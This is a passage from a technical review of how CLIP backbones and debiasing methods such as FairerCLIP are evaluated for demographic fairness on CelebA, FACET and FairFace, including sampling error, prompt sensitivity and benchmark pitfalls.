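| FACET occupations, average EOD | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| FACET occupations, maximum EOD | 48.9 | 49.8 |

The ResNet-50 does better on every measure on CelebA. On FACET, the ViT-L/14 is much better at recognising occupations, while the gender gaps are nearly identical. A developer who picked the ResNet-50 because of its CelebA result would get a worse occupation classifier and no improvement in fairness.

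The reported CelebA gaps are hard to trust because, for both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-L/14, the two EOD figures contradict the paper's own formulas. Under those formulas, the ResNet-50's maximum of 30.0 would require an average of at least 22.5. Both backbones were presumably evaluated with the same code, so their ranking may well be right even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong.

Lian and colleagues also used both backbones for image search. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, the ViT-L/14 put the right picture among its top five results 83.8% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the ResNet-50. But its results were no more balanced by gender and skin tone, with a MaxSkew of 0.134 against 0.133. On Flickr30K, a similar collection, its results were slightly more skewed by gender, at 0.203 against 0.186.

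### Three sets of scores for one backbone

Zero-shot CLIP involves no training on CelebA, so two teams that use the same weights, images and prompts should get identical results. They don't come close. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, report a third set of figures for the ViT-L/14 on blond hair:

| Paper | Backbone | Overall accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy | Average-to-worst gap |
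|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 72.8% | 14.9 |
| Adila and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | 80.6% | 74.3% | 6.3 |
| Zhang and Ré | ViT-L/14 | 71.9% | 62.1% | 9.8 |
| Dehdashtian and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 82.3% | 75.9% | 6.4 |
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 81.9% | 74.0% | 7.9 |

The two ResNet-50 results agree to within two points, but the three ViT-L/14 results differ by up to 16 points overall and 12 in the worst cell. In *FairerCLIP*, the ViT-L/14's gap is more than twice as large as the ResNet-50's. Replacing only the ViT-L/14 gap with the one from Adila and colleagues would make the two backbones look equally fair.

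All three papers used CelebA's standard test split and trained nothing, so neither the choice of test images nor random variation in training explains this. One team might have weighted the cells by their proportions in the training split instead of the test split, but the two splits are so similar that this would typically change overall accuracy by only about a point.

The prompts are the most likely cause. Adila and colleagues used "person with dark hair" and "person with blond hair". Zhang and Ré list only the blond prompt, "A photo of a celebrity with blond hair". Dehdashtian and colleagues don't print their CelebA prompts, but say they followed the experimental settings of earlier work, including Zhang and Ré and *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023). Their ViT-L/14 scores differ from Zhang and Ré's, so they can't have copied every detail.

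Prompts can have an effect this large. When Zhang and Ré added the person's gender to the prompts, the ViT-L/14's overall accuracy rose by ten points, and its worst-cell accuracy overtook the ResNet-50's, at 72.4% against 70.8%. But Adila and colleagues tried the same idea on the ViT-L/14 and its worst-cell accuracy fell from 74.3% to 68.9%.

Zhang and Ré also list only one CelebA template for all their CLIP backbones. A template that suits the ResNet-50 may not suit the ViT-L/14, so part of the difference between them may come from the template.

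The disagreement could also come from the crop or the weights. A different crop can cut off some of the hair. The weights are uncertain because Adila and colleagues loaded CLIP through OpenCLIP, a software library that offers models with the same architecture trained on different collections of images, so "ViT-L/14" alone doesn't identify a model. They probably used OpenAI's weights, since they cite OpenAI's CLIP. Running the three sets of prompts on the same saved image vectors would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts.

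### How one backbone can produce both results

A pair of prompts also sets how readily CLIP answers "blond", and that alone could produce the first two rows of the table. The cell accuracies here are invented, but the cell sizes are those of the test split:

| | Prompt pair A | Prompt pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 92% | 85% |
| Blond men | 84% | 73% |
| Non-blond women | 74% | 85% |
| Non-blond men | 86% | 92% |
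| Overall accuracy | 80.9% | 87.5% |
| Worst-cell accuracy | 74% | 73% |
| Average-to-worst gap | 6.9 | 14.5 |

With Pair B, CLIP predicts "blond" less often. It misses more blond people but becomes more accurate for non-blond people, who appear in 87% of the images, so overall accuracy rises sharply. The worst cell changes from non-blond women to blond men, but worst-cell accuracy hardly changes. The gap between average and worst-cell accuracy doubles mainly because the average rose.

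The published numbers suggest that something like this happened. The test split has 180 blond men, so accuracy on them must be a whole number divided by 180. Getting 133 right gives 73.9% and getting 134 right gives 74.4%, so the 74.3% from Adila and colleagues can't be the accuracy for blond men. Neither can the 74.0% and 62.1% from Zhang and Ré or the 75.9% for ResNet-50 in *FairerCLIP*. The 72.8% for ViT-L/14 in *FairerCLIP* could be, because 131 out of 180 is 72.8%, but it could also come from one of the larger cells, where almost any percentage is possible.

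So blond men, the group that most discussions of this test focus on, are not the worst-scoring group in at least four of the five results. Non-blond women are the most likely candidates, since CLIP could easily mistake them for blond if it associates the word with women. None of the three papers gives zero-shot accuracy for all four groups, so readers can't tell whether two "worst-group" scores refer to the same group.

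One way to reduce the problem is to use the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on the cut-off. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen blond person gets a higher "blond" score than a randomly chosen non-blond person. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. If a new prompt raises or lowers the scores without changing the order of the images, the AUC stays the same. But new wording can also change the order, so the AUC doesn't completely remove the effect of the prompts.

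### Is the difference larger than sampling error?

In *FairerCLIP*, the ViT-L/14's 5.3-point lead over ResNet-50 in overall accuracy is larger than the margin of error. That margin is about 0.7 points if the images are independent, and about 2.3 points if each person appears in 20 pictures and the results on any two of them have a correlation of 0.5.

The linear probe's worst group is almost certainly blond men, on whom ViT-L/14 scores 30.4% and ResNet-50 scores 13.1%. With 180 images, the margin of error on this difference is about 8 points, or 13 if each man appears four times with the same correlation. ViT-L/14's 17-point lead is larger than both margins. Zhang and Ré report a matching result, so the lead is unlikely to be an accident of training. But their result comes from the same blond men, so it doesn't show whether the lead would hold for other people.

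The zero-shot difference in *FairerCLIP*, 75.9% against 72.8%, is too small to be sure of. If the ViT-L/14's worst cell is blond men, its score alone has a margin of error of more than 6 points. If both worst cells are non-blond women, each score has a margin of 0.9 points when the images are treated as independent, and the same allowance for repeated people raises it to nearly 3.

A tester with both sets of predictions can do better than this, because the two backbones classify the same photographs. Photographs that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference. If only the ResNet-50 is right on b of the n images and only the ViT is right on c of them, then

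Difference = (b − c) / n

Standard error ≈ √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose that, of the 180 pictures of blond men, the ResNet-50 alone classifies 23 correctly and the ViT-L/14 alone classifies 17 correctly. The ResNet-50 is ahead by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.5. If the total scores were 137 and 131, treating them as separate samples would give a standard error of 4.6. The paired calculation is better because both backbones are scored on the same pictures, but even its standard error is larger than the difference, so the result doesn't show which backbone is more accurate. The paired formula also treats pictures of the same person as independent, so it is safer to use a bootstrap that resamples people and scores both backbones on each resample.

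Sampling error reflects only which people happened to be sampled. Zhang and Ré's two zero-shot worst-cell scores differ by 12 points, which is probably too much to be chance, but the difference disappeared when the prompts were changed.

### What surveys of hundreds of models found

In their work on trade-offs, Dehdashtian and colleagues tested how more than 100 CLIP models and more than 900 other image networks predict high cheekbones across four groups defined by gender and age. They used prompts for the CLIP models and trained a logistic classifier, a kind of linear probe, on the other networks' image vectors. They grouped the results by training data rather than architecture, so the results don't show whether ResNets or ViTs are fairer.

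CLIP models trained on a web collection called CommonPool tended to have the smallest gaps on CelebA, and those trained on another, DataComp, were marginally more accurate. Since the CLIP models performed poorly on this target, their small gaps are weak evidence of fairness. The differences are more informative on FairFace, where most models predicted gender well and the gaps were between racial groups. CommonPool models were again fairer but less accurate than DataComp models. Across all the CLIP models, higher accuracy on FairFace was associated with larger gaps.

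The 900 other networks could predict high cheekbones because their classifiers were trained on CelebA's labels. The most accurate networks, which were trained on ImageNet22K, a larger version of ImageNet, or on OpenAI's CLIP data, still had an EOD above 11 points and a DPV above 20. Dehdashtian and colleagues write that the more accurate networks were also fairer on CelebA, but they support this with a "high positive correlation" between accuracy and EOD, which would mean that the more accurate networks were less fair. They also place the most accurate networks in the region of high unfairness. The safer reading is that high accuracy did not come with small gaps.

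In the survey, Dehdashtian and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 trained on the same photographs to estimate the best accuracy a network could reach at each level of unfairness. All CLIP models fell far short of this limit on CelebA. On FairFace, some supervised networks exceeded it, which is possible because they had learned from extra images. The researchers calculated the limit without setting aside any test images, so it is a rough guide and may not be reachable for new people.

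*FairerCLIP* includes a smaller survey that tests how well over 100 CLIP models classify people in the Chicago Face Database as attractive or unattractive. Several had an accuracy near zero in their worst cell, and Dehdashtian and colleagues found that this happened regardless of model size or training data. Such an accuracy is far worse than guessing and means that the model misclassified nearly everyone in that cell, for example by labeling almost every attractive man unattractive.

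These surveys cover many more models than the two-backbone tests, but the models' size, architecture and training data vary together. If most CommonPool models were also small, for instance, their smaller gaps could come from their size rather than their training data. Separating the causes would require comparing models that differ in only one of these respects.

### Does a larger backbone help?

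Comparisons between ViTs of different sizes leave out the question of architecture and give mixed answers. *BendVLM* (2024) compares a ViT-B/16 with a ViT-L/14 on CelebA hair colour, using AUC:

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the worst group | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| MaxSkew by gender | 0.377 | 0.307 |

The larger model, the ViT-L/14, is better on both. Because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, this is better evidence about the backbones than a difference in worst-cell accuracy would be. The ViT-L/14 still has a sizeable skew. Its MaxSkew of 0.307 means that on average one gender's share of the search results was about 1.36 times its share of the collection, compared with 1.46 times for the ViT-B/16.

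Other tests show almost no effect of model size. With the prompts from Adila and colleagues, a ViT-B/32 had an overall accuracy of 80.1% and a worst-cell accuracy of 72.7%, both within two points of the ViT-L/14. In *FairerCLIP*, the two models had the same MaxSkew by gender on FairFace, 0.206, for searches such as "a photo of a criminal person". The larger model was slightly more skewed by race (0.768 against 0.743).

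Changing the text encoder had a larger effect than changing the model size. Adila and colleagues also tested AltCLIP, which keeps CLIP's image encoder but has a new text encoder. Its worst-cell accuracy was 79.7%, more than five points above the ordinary ViT-L/14, and its average-to-worst gap was 2.6 points instead of 6.3. A zero-shot test always measures an image encoder and a text encoder together, so its results can't be credited to the image backbone alone.

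### Why ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 are a poor match

Researchers usually compare ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, as *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) does. This pair suits debiasing research, because a method that works on two very different models is more likely to work on a third. But because the two backbones differ in much more than architecture, comparing them is a poor way to find out whether convolution or self-attention is fairer.

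| CLIP model | All parameters | Image encoder | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 102 million | 38 million | 64 million |
| ViT-B/16 | 150 million | 86 million | 63 million |
| ViT-L/14 | 428 million | 304 million | 124 million |

The ViT-L/14's image encoder has eight times as many parameters as the ResNet-50's, and its text encoder has about twice as many. If the ViT-L/14 does better with a linear probe, the reason could be its size, its architecture or both.

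The ViT-B/16 is a closer match to the ResNet-50. Their text encoders are about the same size, although the ViT-B/16's image encoder is still more than twice as large. If similar computation matters more than similar size, the ViT-B/32 may be closer still, because its patches are larger and it processes only 49 per image instead of 196.

OpenAI trained CLIP's ResNet-50 and vision transformer models on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so comparisons that use OpenAI's weights aren't confounded by differences in training data. Comparing CLIP's vision transformer with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would reintroduce that confound. The ImageNet model also has no text encoder, so it can't do zero-shot classification.

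### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

To measure the effect of architecture, a researcher would train a ResNet and a ViT from scratch and keep the following the same:

- **Training data.** Both models see the same images and captions, the same number of times.
- **Size.** The image encoders have similar numbers of parameters, or need similar amounts of computing per image. These can't always both match, so the report should state which one does.
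- **Text encoder.** Both models use the same design, and their vectors have the same number of entries. The ResNet-50's image vectors have 1,024 and the ViT-L/14's have 768, so a linear probe on the ResNet-50 has more weights to fit.
- **Images.** Both models get the same crop at the same resolution.
- **Prompts.** Both models run on the same ten or so pairs of prompts, and the report gives the range of results. If the researcher picks the best pair for each model, both get the same choices and the same validation images.
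- **Probe settings.** Both probes get the same search over training settings and the same rule for choosing the winner. Choosing by overall accuracy can favour a different backbone from choosing by worst-cell accuracy.

The researcher would also have to train each design several times. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can have different gaps between demographic groups, and you can't measure that variation by comparing one ResNet with one ViT. Training full-size CLIP repeatedly takes a lot of compute, so this experiment is more practical with smaller models, though their results may not carry over to larger ones.

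Most testers only need to choose between existing models. They can run OpenAI's ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 on their own target, with the read-out they plan to use, and publish the accuracy and AUC for every group. Differences in the scores are more likely to come from size than architecture if the ViT-B/16 scores close to the ResNet-50 and the ViT-L/14 is far from both, and more likely to come from architecture if the two ViTs score alike and the ResNet-50 does not.

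## Testing whether debiasing, tuning or a larger model narrows the gap

A tester who finds a gap can correct CLIP's vectors, train a better classifier or switch to a larger model. Published results for these remedies vary widely. FairerCLIP, a well-known correction, shrank a gap by 13 points in its own paper but by 0.4 points in a later benchmark, partly because the two papers measured different gaps.

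### Projecting gender out of the text vectors

The simplest correction changes only the text vectors. Subtract the vector for "a photo of a man" from the one for "a photo of a woman" and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction g that roughly represents gender. Then remove the part of each hair prompt's vector t that points along g, and scale what is left to length one:

t′ = t − (t · g) g

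In an invented two-dimensional example, the first coordinate is gender (positive for women) and the second is hair colour (positive for blond), so g = (1, 0). The blond prompt is (0.6, 0.8), because captions about blond hair mostly describe women, and the dark prompt is (−0.6, −0.8). Removing gender from the blond prompt leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). The dark prompt becomes (0, −1).

| Photograph | Image vector | Similarity to "blond" before | Similarity to "blond" after |
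|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Blond man | (−0.96, 0.28) | −0.35 | 0.28 |
| Dark-haired woman | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.35 | −0.28 |

The similarity to "dark" is always the negative of the similarity to "blond", so CLIP predicts "blond" when the similarity to "blond" is positive. Before the correction, it misclassifies the blond man and the dark-haired woman, and afterwards it classifies everyone correctly.

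In real vectors, the difference between "woman" and "man" probably also includes things that go with gender in captions, such as makeup and long hair, so removing it can also remove some information about hair colour. Lian and colleagues argue that the existing method Orth-Proj removes even more. It removes everything spanned by prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", including the meaning of "doctor" that they share.

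Orth-Proj did poorly when Dehdashtian and colleagues tested it on image searches in FairFace. It lowered the gender MaxSkew of a ViT-B/32 from 0.206 to 0.146 but raised that of a ViT-L/14 from 0.206 to 0.349. An extended version, Orth-Cali, does better in places. It raised the ResNet-50's worst-cell accuracy on blond hair from 75.9% to 82.2%, more than FairerCLIP did without training labels.

### How FairerCLIP works

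FairerCLIP learns two new mappings, one for image vectors and one for text vectors, while CLIP itself stays frozen. Dehdashtian and colleagues choose the mappings that maximise

Dep(Z_I, Y) − τ Dep(Z_I, S) + Dep(Z_T, Y) − τ Dep(Z_T, S) + τ_z Dep(Z_I, Z_T)

Z_I and Z_T are the mapped image and text vectors, Y is the target (hair colour) and S is the group (gender). Dep is a simplified version of HSIC, the dependence measure that the same researchers used to compare their two backbones. The formula rewards vectors for carrying information about hair, penalises them for carrying information about gender, and keeps images and texts comparable. The weights τ and τ_z, which were 0.8 and 0.5 for CelebA, set how much the last two goals matter.

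Without training labels, the method runs like this:

1. Use CLIP's prompts to guess the hair colour and gender of everyone in the training images.
2. Hold the text mapping fixed and solve for the best image mapping, then do the reverse. Each step has an exact solution.
3. Guess everyone's hair colour again from the new vectors. Keep the original gender guesses, because the new vectors contain less information about gender.
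4. Repeat the second and third steps until the stopping condition is met.

With two hair colours, each mapping outputs a single number. The cosine similarity of two single numbers depends only on whether they have the same sign, so the result is in effect a hair-colour classifier trained on CelebA. It would have to be retrained to predict wavy hair. "Without labels" applies only to the training images, since the researchers used the validation split's labels to choose the settings.

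These are their results for blond hair. Methods marked "hair labels" were trained with the true hair colours, but those that also needed gender labels used CLIP's guesses.

| Method | ViT-L/14, overall | ViT-L/14, worst cell | ResNet-50, overall | ResNet-50, worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 87.6% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 75.9% |
| Orth-Cali | 86.2% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 82.2% |
| FairerCLIP, no training labels | 88.0% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 80.4% |
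| FairerCLIP, hair labels | 87.8% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 81.5% |
| Contrastive adapter, hair labels | 90.4% | 83.9% | 90.8% | 88.4% |
| DFR with upsampling, hair labels | 91.2% | 83.9% | 91.3% | 89.9% |

On the ViT-L/14, FairerCLIP raises worst-cell accuracy by 13 points without lowering overall accuracy. If the worst cell is the 180 blond men, the margin of error on that rise is about 8 points, or more after allowing for repeated pictures of the same man. On the ResNet-50, the two older methods in the last rows have clearly higher worst-cell accuracy than FairerCLIP, and their overall accuracy is higher on both backbones.

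An ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time, suggests that the penalty on gender information produces most of the gain. With τ, the weight on that penalty, set to zero, the worst cell reached only 75.0%. Keeping CLIP's first guesses about hair instead of updating them gave 81.1%. FairerCLIP trains on CelebA in 222 seconds, compared with 20,602 for the contrastive adapter.

### An EOD too small to measure

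For high cheekbones, Dehdashtian and colleagues report an EOD of 0.005 percentage points on the ViT-L/14. For the ResNet-50, they report 0.02 in their table but 0.002 in their text. The differences among these three figures are too small for the test to detect.

A single picture of a man changes the EOD by at least 0.013 points, since the test split has 7,715 men. Sampling error is far larger. The margin of error on the EOD would be 1.1 points even if everyone in the split had high cheekbones and the classifier identified about 80% of them. The safe conclusion is that FairerCLIP made the gap very small on these images, compared with 19.0 and 14.0 points for linear probes on the two backbones. Its accuracy was only about one point lower than theirs.

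### A closed-form method that needs no training

Lian and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no training images or labels. A language model, GPT-5 in their main experiments, rewrites the prompt for each group, for instance as "a photo of a male doctor", and then produces variants such as "a photo of a masculine doctor". CLIP encodes all the versions for a group, and the average of their embeddings, scaled to length one, becomes the group's prototype. The method treats only the differences between prototypes as gender and removes those directions, so the shared meaning of "doctor" mostly survives.

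The method then removes part of the gender component instead of all of it. Let p be the length of the part of a vector that lies along the gender directions, and q the length of the rest, so that p² + q² = 1. The corrected vector keeps a gender component of length

α = (E − q √(E² − p²)) / (E² + q²), where E = p + (1 − q) / p

This is the point where the gender component left in the vector equals the distance the vector has moved from the original, each measured as a share of its maximum.

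The blond prompt from the earlier example has p = 0.6 and q = 0.8, which gives E = 0.933 and α = 0.24. The formula therefore moves the prompt from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.24, 0.97), keeping 40% of its gender component. For any vector, it keeps between 38% and 50% of that component, so it is a fixed compromise and not an attempt to remove the component entirely.

That explains why correcting both images and texts helps. Correcting only the prompts raises the blond man's similarity to "blond" from −0.35 to 0.04, which is barely enough. Correcting his image vector too raises it to 0.77. In the real test on CelebA, the maximum EOD was 41.1 with only the text corrected, 41.7 with only the images corrected and 40.1 with both.

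Lian and colleagues tested hair colour on four gender-and-age groups. As with the uncorrected models, their two EOD figures don't match their formulas, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

| Method | ViT-L/14, F1 | ViT-L/14, average EOD | ResNet-50, F1 | ResNet-50, average EOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 54.0 | 25.1 | 60.7 | 15.3 |
| Orth-Proj | 49.3 | 26.0 | 56.4 | 14.6 |
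| FairerCLIP | 53.1 | 24.0 | 56.6 | 14.2 |
| RoboShot | 52.3 | 23.3 | 55.8 | 10.9 |
| Closed-form method | 56.5 | 23.6 | 58.5 | 11.5 |

RoboShot, by Adila and colleagues, leaves slightly smaller gaps than the closed-form method but preserves accuracy less well. On the ViT-L/14, however, no correction removes more than about 7% of the average EOD. Bias falls much more in image search. On Flickr30K, the closed-form method cuts the ViT-L/14's gender MaxSkew from 0.203 to 0.118, while the share of searches with the right picture in the top five falls only from 91.0% to 90.4%.

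The "utility guarantees" in the paper's title are weak in practice. The method provably limits how much the similarity between an image and a text can change. If both vectors have a small gender component of 0.1, the limit is about 0.12. CLIP's choices often depend on differences of a few hundredths, so a change well within the limit could still flip a prediction. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers the geometry of the vectors, not scores such as F1.

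### Why does FairerCLIP do so much better in its own paper?

| Test | Backbone | Measure | CLIP | With FairerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, by gender | ViT-L/14 | Worst-cell accuracy | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| Wavy hair, by gender | ViT-B/16 | Between-group accuracy gap | 15.97 | 15.56 |
| Blond hair, by gender and age | ViT-L/14 | Average EOD | 25.1 | 24.0 |
| FACET occupations, by gender | ViT-L/14 | Average EOD | 8.9 | 9.2 |

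The first row comes from Dehdashtian and colleagues, the second from Tan and colleagues and the last two from Lian and colleagues.

The different measures explain some of this, because a between-group accuracy gap depends partly on base rates, which no change to CLIP's vectors can alter. But they can't fully explain the result for wavy hair, where the equalized odds difference also hardly moved, from 16.3 points to 16.2. The accuracy gap shrank slightly only because accuracy fell more for men (0.5 points) than for women (0.1 points).

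The training data may matter more. In its own paper, FairerCLIP was trained on 162,770 CelebA images and tested on others from the same dataset. Lian and colleagues write that FairerCLIP relies on face datasets such as FairFace. If they trained it on FairFace for this comparison, they were testing it on photographs from other datasets, which would also explain why it did badly on FACET's full-body pictures.

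Another possible explanation is the quality of CLIP's first guesses. They were right for about 88% of test images in the original hair-colour test but only 74% for wavy hair, where always answering "not wavy" would score 68%. If Tan and colleagues also trained FairerCLIP on CLIP's guesses, its training labels were much worse for wavy hair. The annotators' wavy-hair labels are also unreliable, which limits what any method can achieve.

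Finally, Dehdashtian and colleagues chose their settings for the test they reported and knew their own method best, which could produce a flattering result even if nobody did anything wrong. Running the original code on one set of images, for both blond and wavy hair and with the same backbone, would distinguish between most of these explanations.

### A benchmark in which no group may lose

Tan and colleagues built a benchmark, NH-Fair, to compare methods under the same conditions. They first tuned the training settings of an ordinary classifier, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They then tuned 13 debiasing and general training methods in the same way, with 100 to 200 attempts for each method on each dataset. The project took more than 10,000 hours on A100 GPUs.

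For the ordinary classifier, they picked the version closest to the best accuracy that any version had reached for each group. They then compared each method's accuracy with this baseline, group by group. Suppose that the baseline is right for 84% of women and 91% of men:

| Women | Men | Gap | How the benchmark treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 91% | 6 | Preferred, because no group loses |
| 86% | 89% | 3 | A compromise, considered only if nothing meets the first standard |
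| 82% | 85% | 3 | Harmful to both groups, and a last resort |
| 83% | 92% | 9 | Rejected |

The second and third rows have the same gap, but only one shows an improvement for women, so a paper that reported only the gap would make the two look equally good.

On CelebA, the tuned ordinary classifier correctly identified whether hair was wavy in 86.57% of images, with a gap of 6.76 points between women and men. Only three of the 13 methods had a smaller gap, and the table shows them with two others. The accuracies for women and men are calculated from the published gap and worst-group accuracy.

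| Method | Women | Men | Gap | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary classifier | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.76 | 18.1 |
| DFR | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.74 | 18.2 |
| GroupDRO | 83.5% | 89.8% | 6.31 | 21.3 |
| GapReg | 83.2% | 89.1% | 5.90 | 6.1 |
| RandAugment | 83.9% | 90.7% | 6.80 | 18.3 |
| MCDP | 77.1% | 84.7% | 7.52 | 10.4 |

GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with high errors, and GapReg penalises differences between groups during training. Both made the classifier slightly worse for women and men, so both failed the no-harm rule. However, GapReg cut the equalized odds difference by two-thirds while lowering overall accuracy by about one point. Someone who cares mainly about equal error rates could reasonably call that a success, although the result varied a lot between training runs.

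Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment, which randomly rotates, shifts and otherwise alters the training images and makes no use of group labels. They say it often improves fairness as well as accuracy. Their own results support the accuracy part better:

| Dataset | Target and groups | Ordinary classifier: score, gap | RandAugment: score, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Wavy hair, by gender | 86.57, 6.76 | 86.72, 6.80 |
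| UTKFace | Gender, white and other people | 92.75, 2.26 | 93.19, 2.34 |
| FairFace | Seven ethnic groups, by gender | 66.76, 0.87 | 68.37, 1.44 |
| FACET | Visible face, by gender | 67.55, 4.31 | 67.83, 3.78 |
| HAM10000 | Malignant skin lesion, by age | 88.35, 4.11 | 89.09, 4.99 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Malignant skin condition, by skin type | 89.74, 2.92 | 91.29, 2.51 |
| Waterbirds | Type of bird, by background | 85.63, 2.87 | 86.09, 3.14 |

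The scores are AUCs for the two medical datasets and accuracies for the others. RandAugment raised the score on all seven datasets but widened the gap on five. It is worth trying because it doesn't harm any group, but it doesn't reliably narrow the gap.

### Tuning can look like debiasing

Switching the optimiser, the procedure that updates a network's weights, changed the gap on CelebA more than any debiasing method narrowed it. The ordinary classifier had a gap of 6.76 points with SGD and 7.89 with Adam, two common optimisers. GapReg improved on the tuned baseline by 0.86 points. Researchers who tuned their own method but left the baseline on Adam could therefore report a gain of more than a point that came only from the optimiser.

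Across the seven datasets and five measures, Tan and colleagues found that the choice of optimiser caused more variation than batch size or network depth in 23 of 35 cases. On CelebA, a 101-layer ResNet had almost the same accuracy as the 18-layer one and a slightly larger gap. Pretraining usually improved accuracy but didn't consistently narrow gaps.

Choosing the final version of a model can also make debiasing look more effective than it is. The selected versions of DFR met the no-harm standard on all seven datasets when tested on the validation images, but on only two when tested on the test images, probably because the version that scores best out of many does so partly by luck.

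### Problems with the CelebA test in the benchmark

The benchmark's overview table swaps the bracketed letters for CelebA's target and gender splits, but the percentages are in the right columns. It lists the target as 68% "F" and 32% "M", and gender as 41.7% "N" and 58.3% "P". The 68% and 32% are the shares of images without and with wavy hair, and 41.7% of the images are male.

The choice of test images is a more serious problem. Tan and colleagues split datasets at random unless they say otherwise, and their results suggest they did this with CelebA. Zero-shot CLIP's accuracy varies between their runs, which can't happen if the test images stay the same. The accuracies also imply that 58% of the test images show women, as in CelebA as a whole, compared with 61% in the official test split.

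If the split was random by image rather than by person, nearly everyone in the test set also appears in the training set, which the official split is meant to prevent. By Liu and Guo's figures, always guessing a person's more common wavy-hair label would be right for about 82% of their pictures. The classifier's 86.57% is therefore probably higher than it would score on new people. CLIP and the language models below weren't trained on these labels, so comparing them with the classifier may be unfair.

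### Models that answer in words

Large vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in text. Tan and colleagues asked 12 of them whether the person in each CelebA photograph had wavy hair and told them to answer "Yes" or "No". For comparison, CLIP was right for 74.1% of the images, with a gap of 16.0 points. The last column can be calculated from the accuracies and the share of women in the test.

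| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Gap | Less accurate for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7 billion | 50.2% | 5.9 | Men |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 13 billion | 46.5% | 13.0 | Men |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34 billion | 44.8% | 20.8 | Men |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 65.0% | 2.8 | Men |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32 billion | 42.6% | 25.3 | Men |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 68.8% | 4.7 | Men |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 45.1% | 13.6 | Men |
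| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 66.2% | 1.8 | Men |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 74.0% | 4.5 | Women |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 82.0% | 9.6 | Women |
| Llama 3.2 | 90 billion | 76.2% | 17.9 | Women |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 83.7% | 7.6 | Women |

Seven of the 12 models, including the two with the smallest gaps, were less accurate than always answering "No", which would be right for 68% of the images. The weaker models probably make more mistakes about men because they say "Yes" too often and fewer men than women have wavy hair. The size of the gap doesn't show which group a model does worse on, and that group differs between LLaVA and Llama.

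Larger models weren't reliably fairer. LLaVA's gap grew with each increase in size, and the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 was both less accurate and less even across groups than the 11-billion-parameter version. From the smallest to the largest model, the average gap over five datasets grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points for LLaVA but shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemma. Tan and colleagues advise trying another family of models before moving to a larger one.

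The wording of the question can matter more than either. With the original question, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a gap of 1.8 points. When the researchers asked it to "Classify hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. Output: Yes or No", its accuracy rose to 74.8% and its gap to 23.6 points. Judging by the accuracies, it also switched from being worse for men to being worse for women. The second prompt is poorly worded, because it isn't clear what "Yes" refers to, but the change shows that a result from one prompt is weak evidence. All these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are also weak evidence about the best current ones.

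### Do other datasets give a clearer answer?

Researchers can use FairFace, UTKFace and FACET to check whether a result depends on CelebA, but the task matters as much as the dataset. On UTKFace, the largest model in each family predicted gender with about 97% accuracy, and the gap between white people and others was at most 2.4 points. This test leaves little room for improvement, and it requires models to guess people's gender.

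FACET's visible-face test is hardly informative. About 67% of the people are labelled as having no visible face, so always answering "not visible" scores 67%. The tuned classifier reached 67.6% and the largest Qwen model 68.4%. LLaVA had a gap of only 0.7 points, but its accuracy was 58%, worse than always answering "not visible". The occupation test by Lian and colleagues is a better use of FACET, because CLIP can do the task fairly well. Their correction lowered the ViT-L/14's average EOD on that test from 8.9 to 8.3 and left its F1 score almost unchanged.

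Refusals can also make a test impossible. When Tan and colleagues asked models to describe the ethnic background of people in FairFace, the two Llama 3.2 models refused 81% and 95% of the time. Refusing may well be the right response to that question, but the few remaining answers can't show whether a model treats groups equally.

### Questions to ask about a claimed improvement

- Did accuracy rise for the group that was worse off, or did the gap shrink because another group lost?
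- Is the model clearly better than always giving the more common answer?
- Which gap shrank? Ask for the accuracy of every cell, and check whether the other measures improved too.
- Did the baseline get the same search over optimisers and other settings as the new method?
- Which labels did the researchers use for training and for choosing settings? "Without labels" may refer only to training.
- Did any of the people in the test also appear in the training images?
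- Is the improvement larger than the uncertainty from both repeated training and the number of people in the smallest cell?
- Does it survive a reasonable change of prompt?
- Has another team found a similar improvement on a different target, backbone and dataset?
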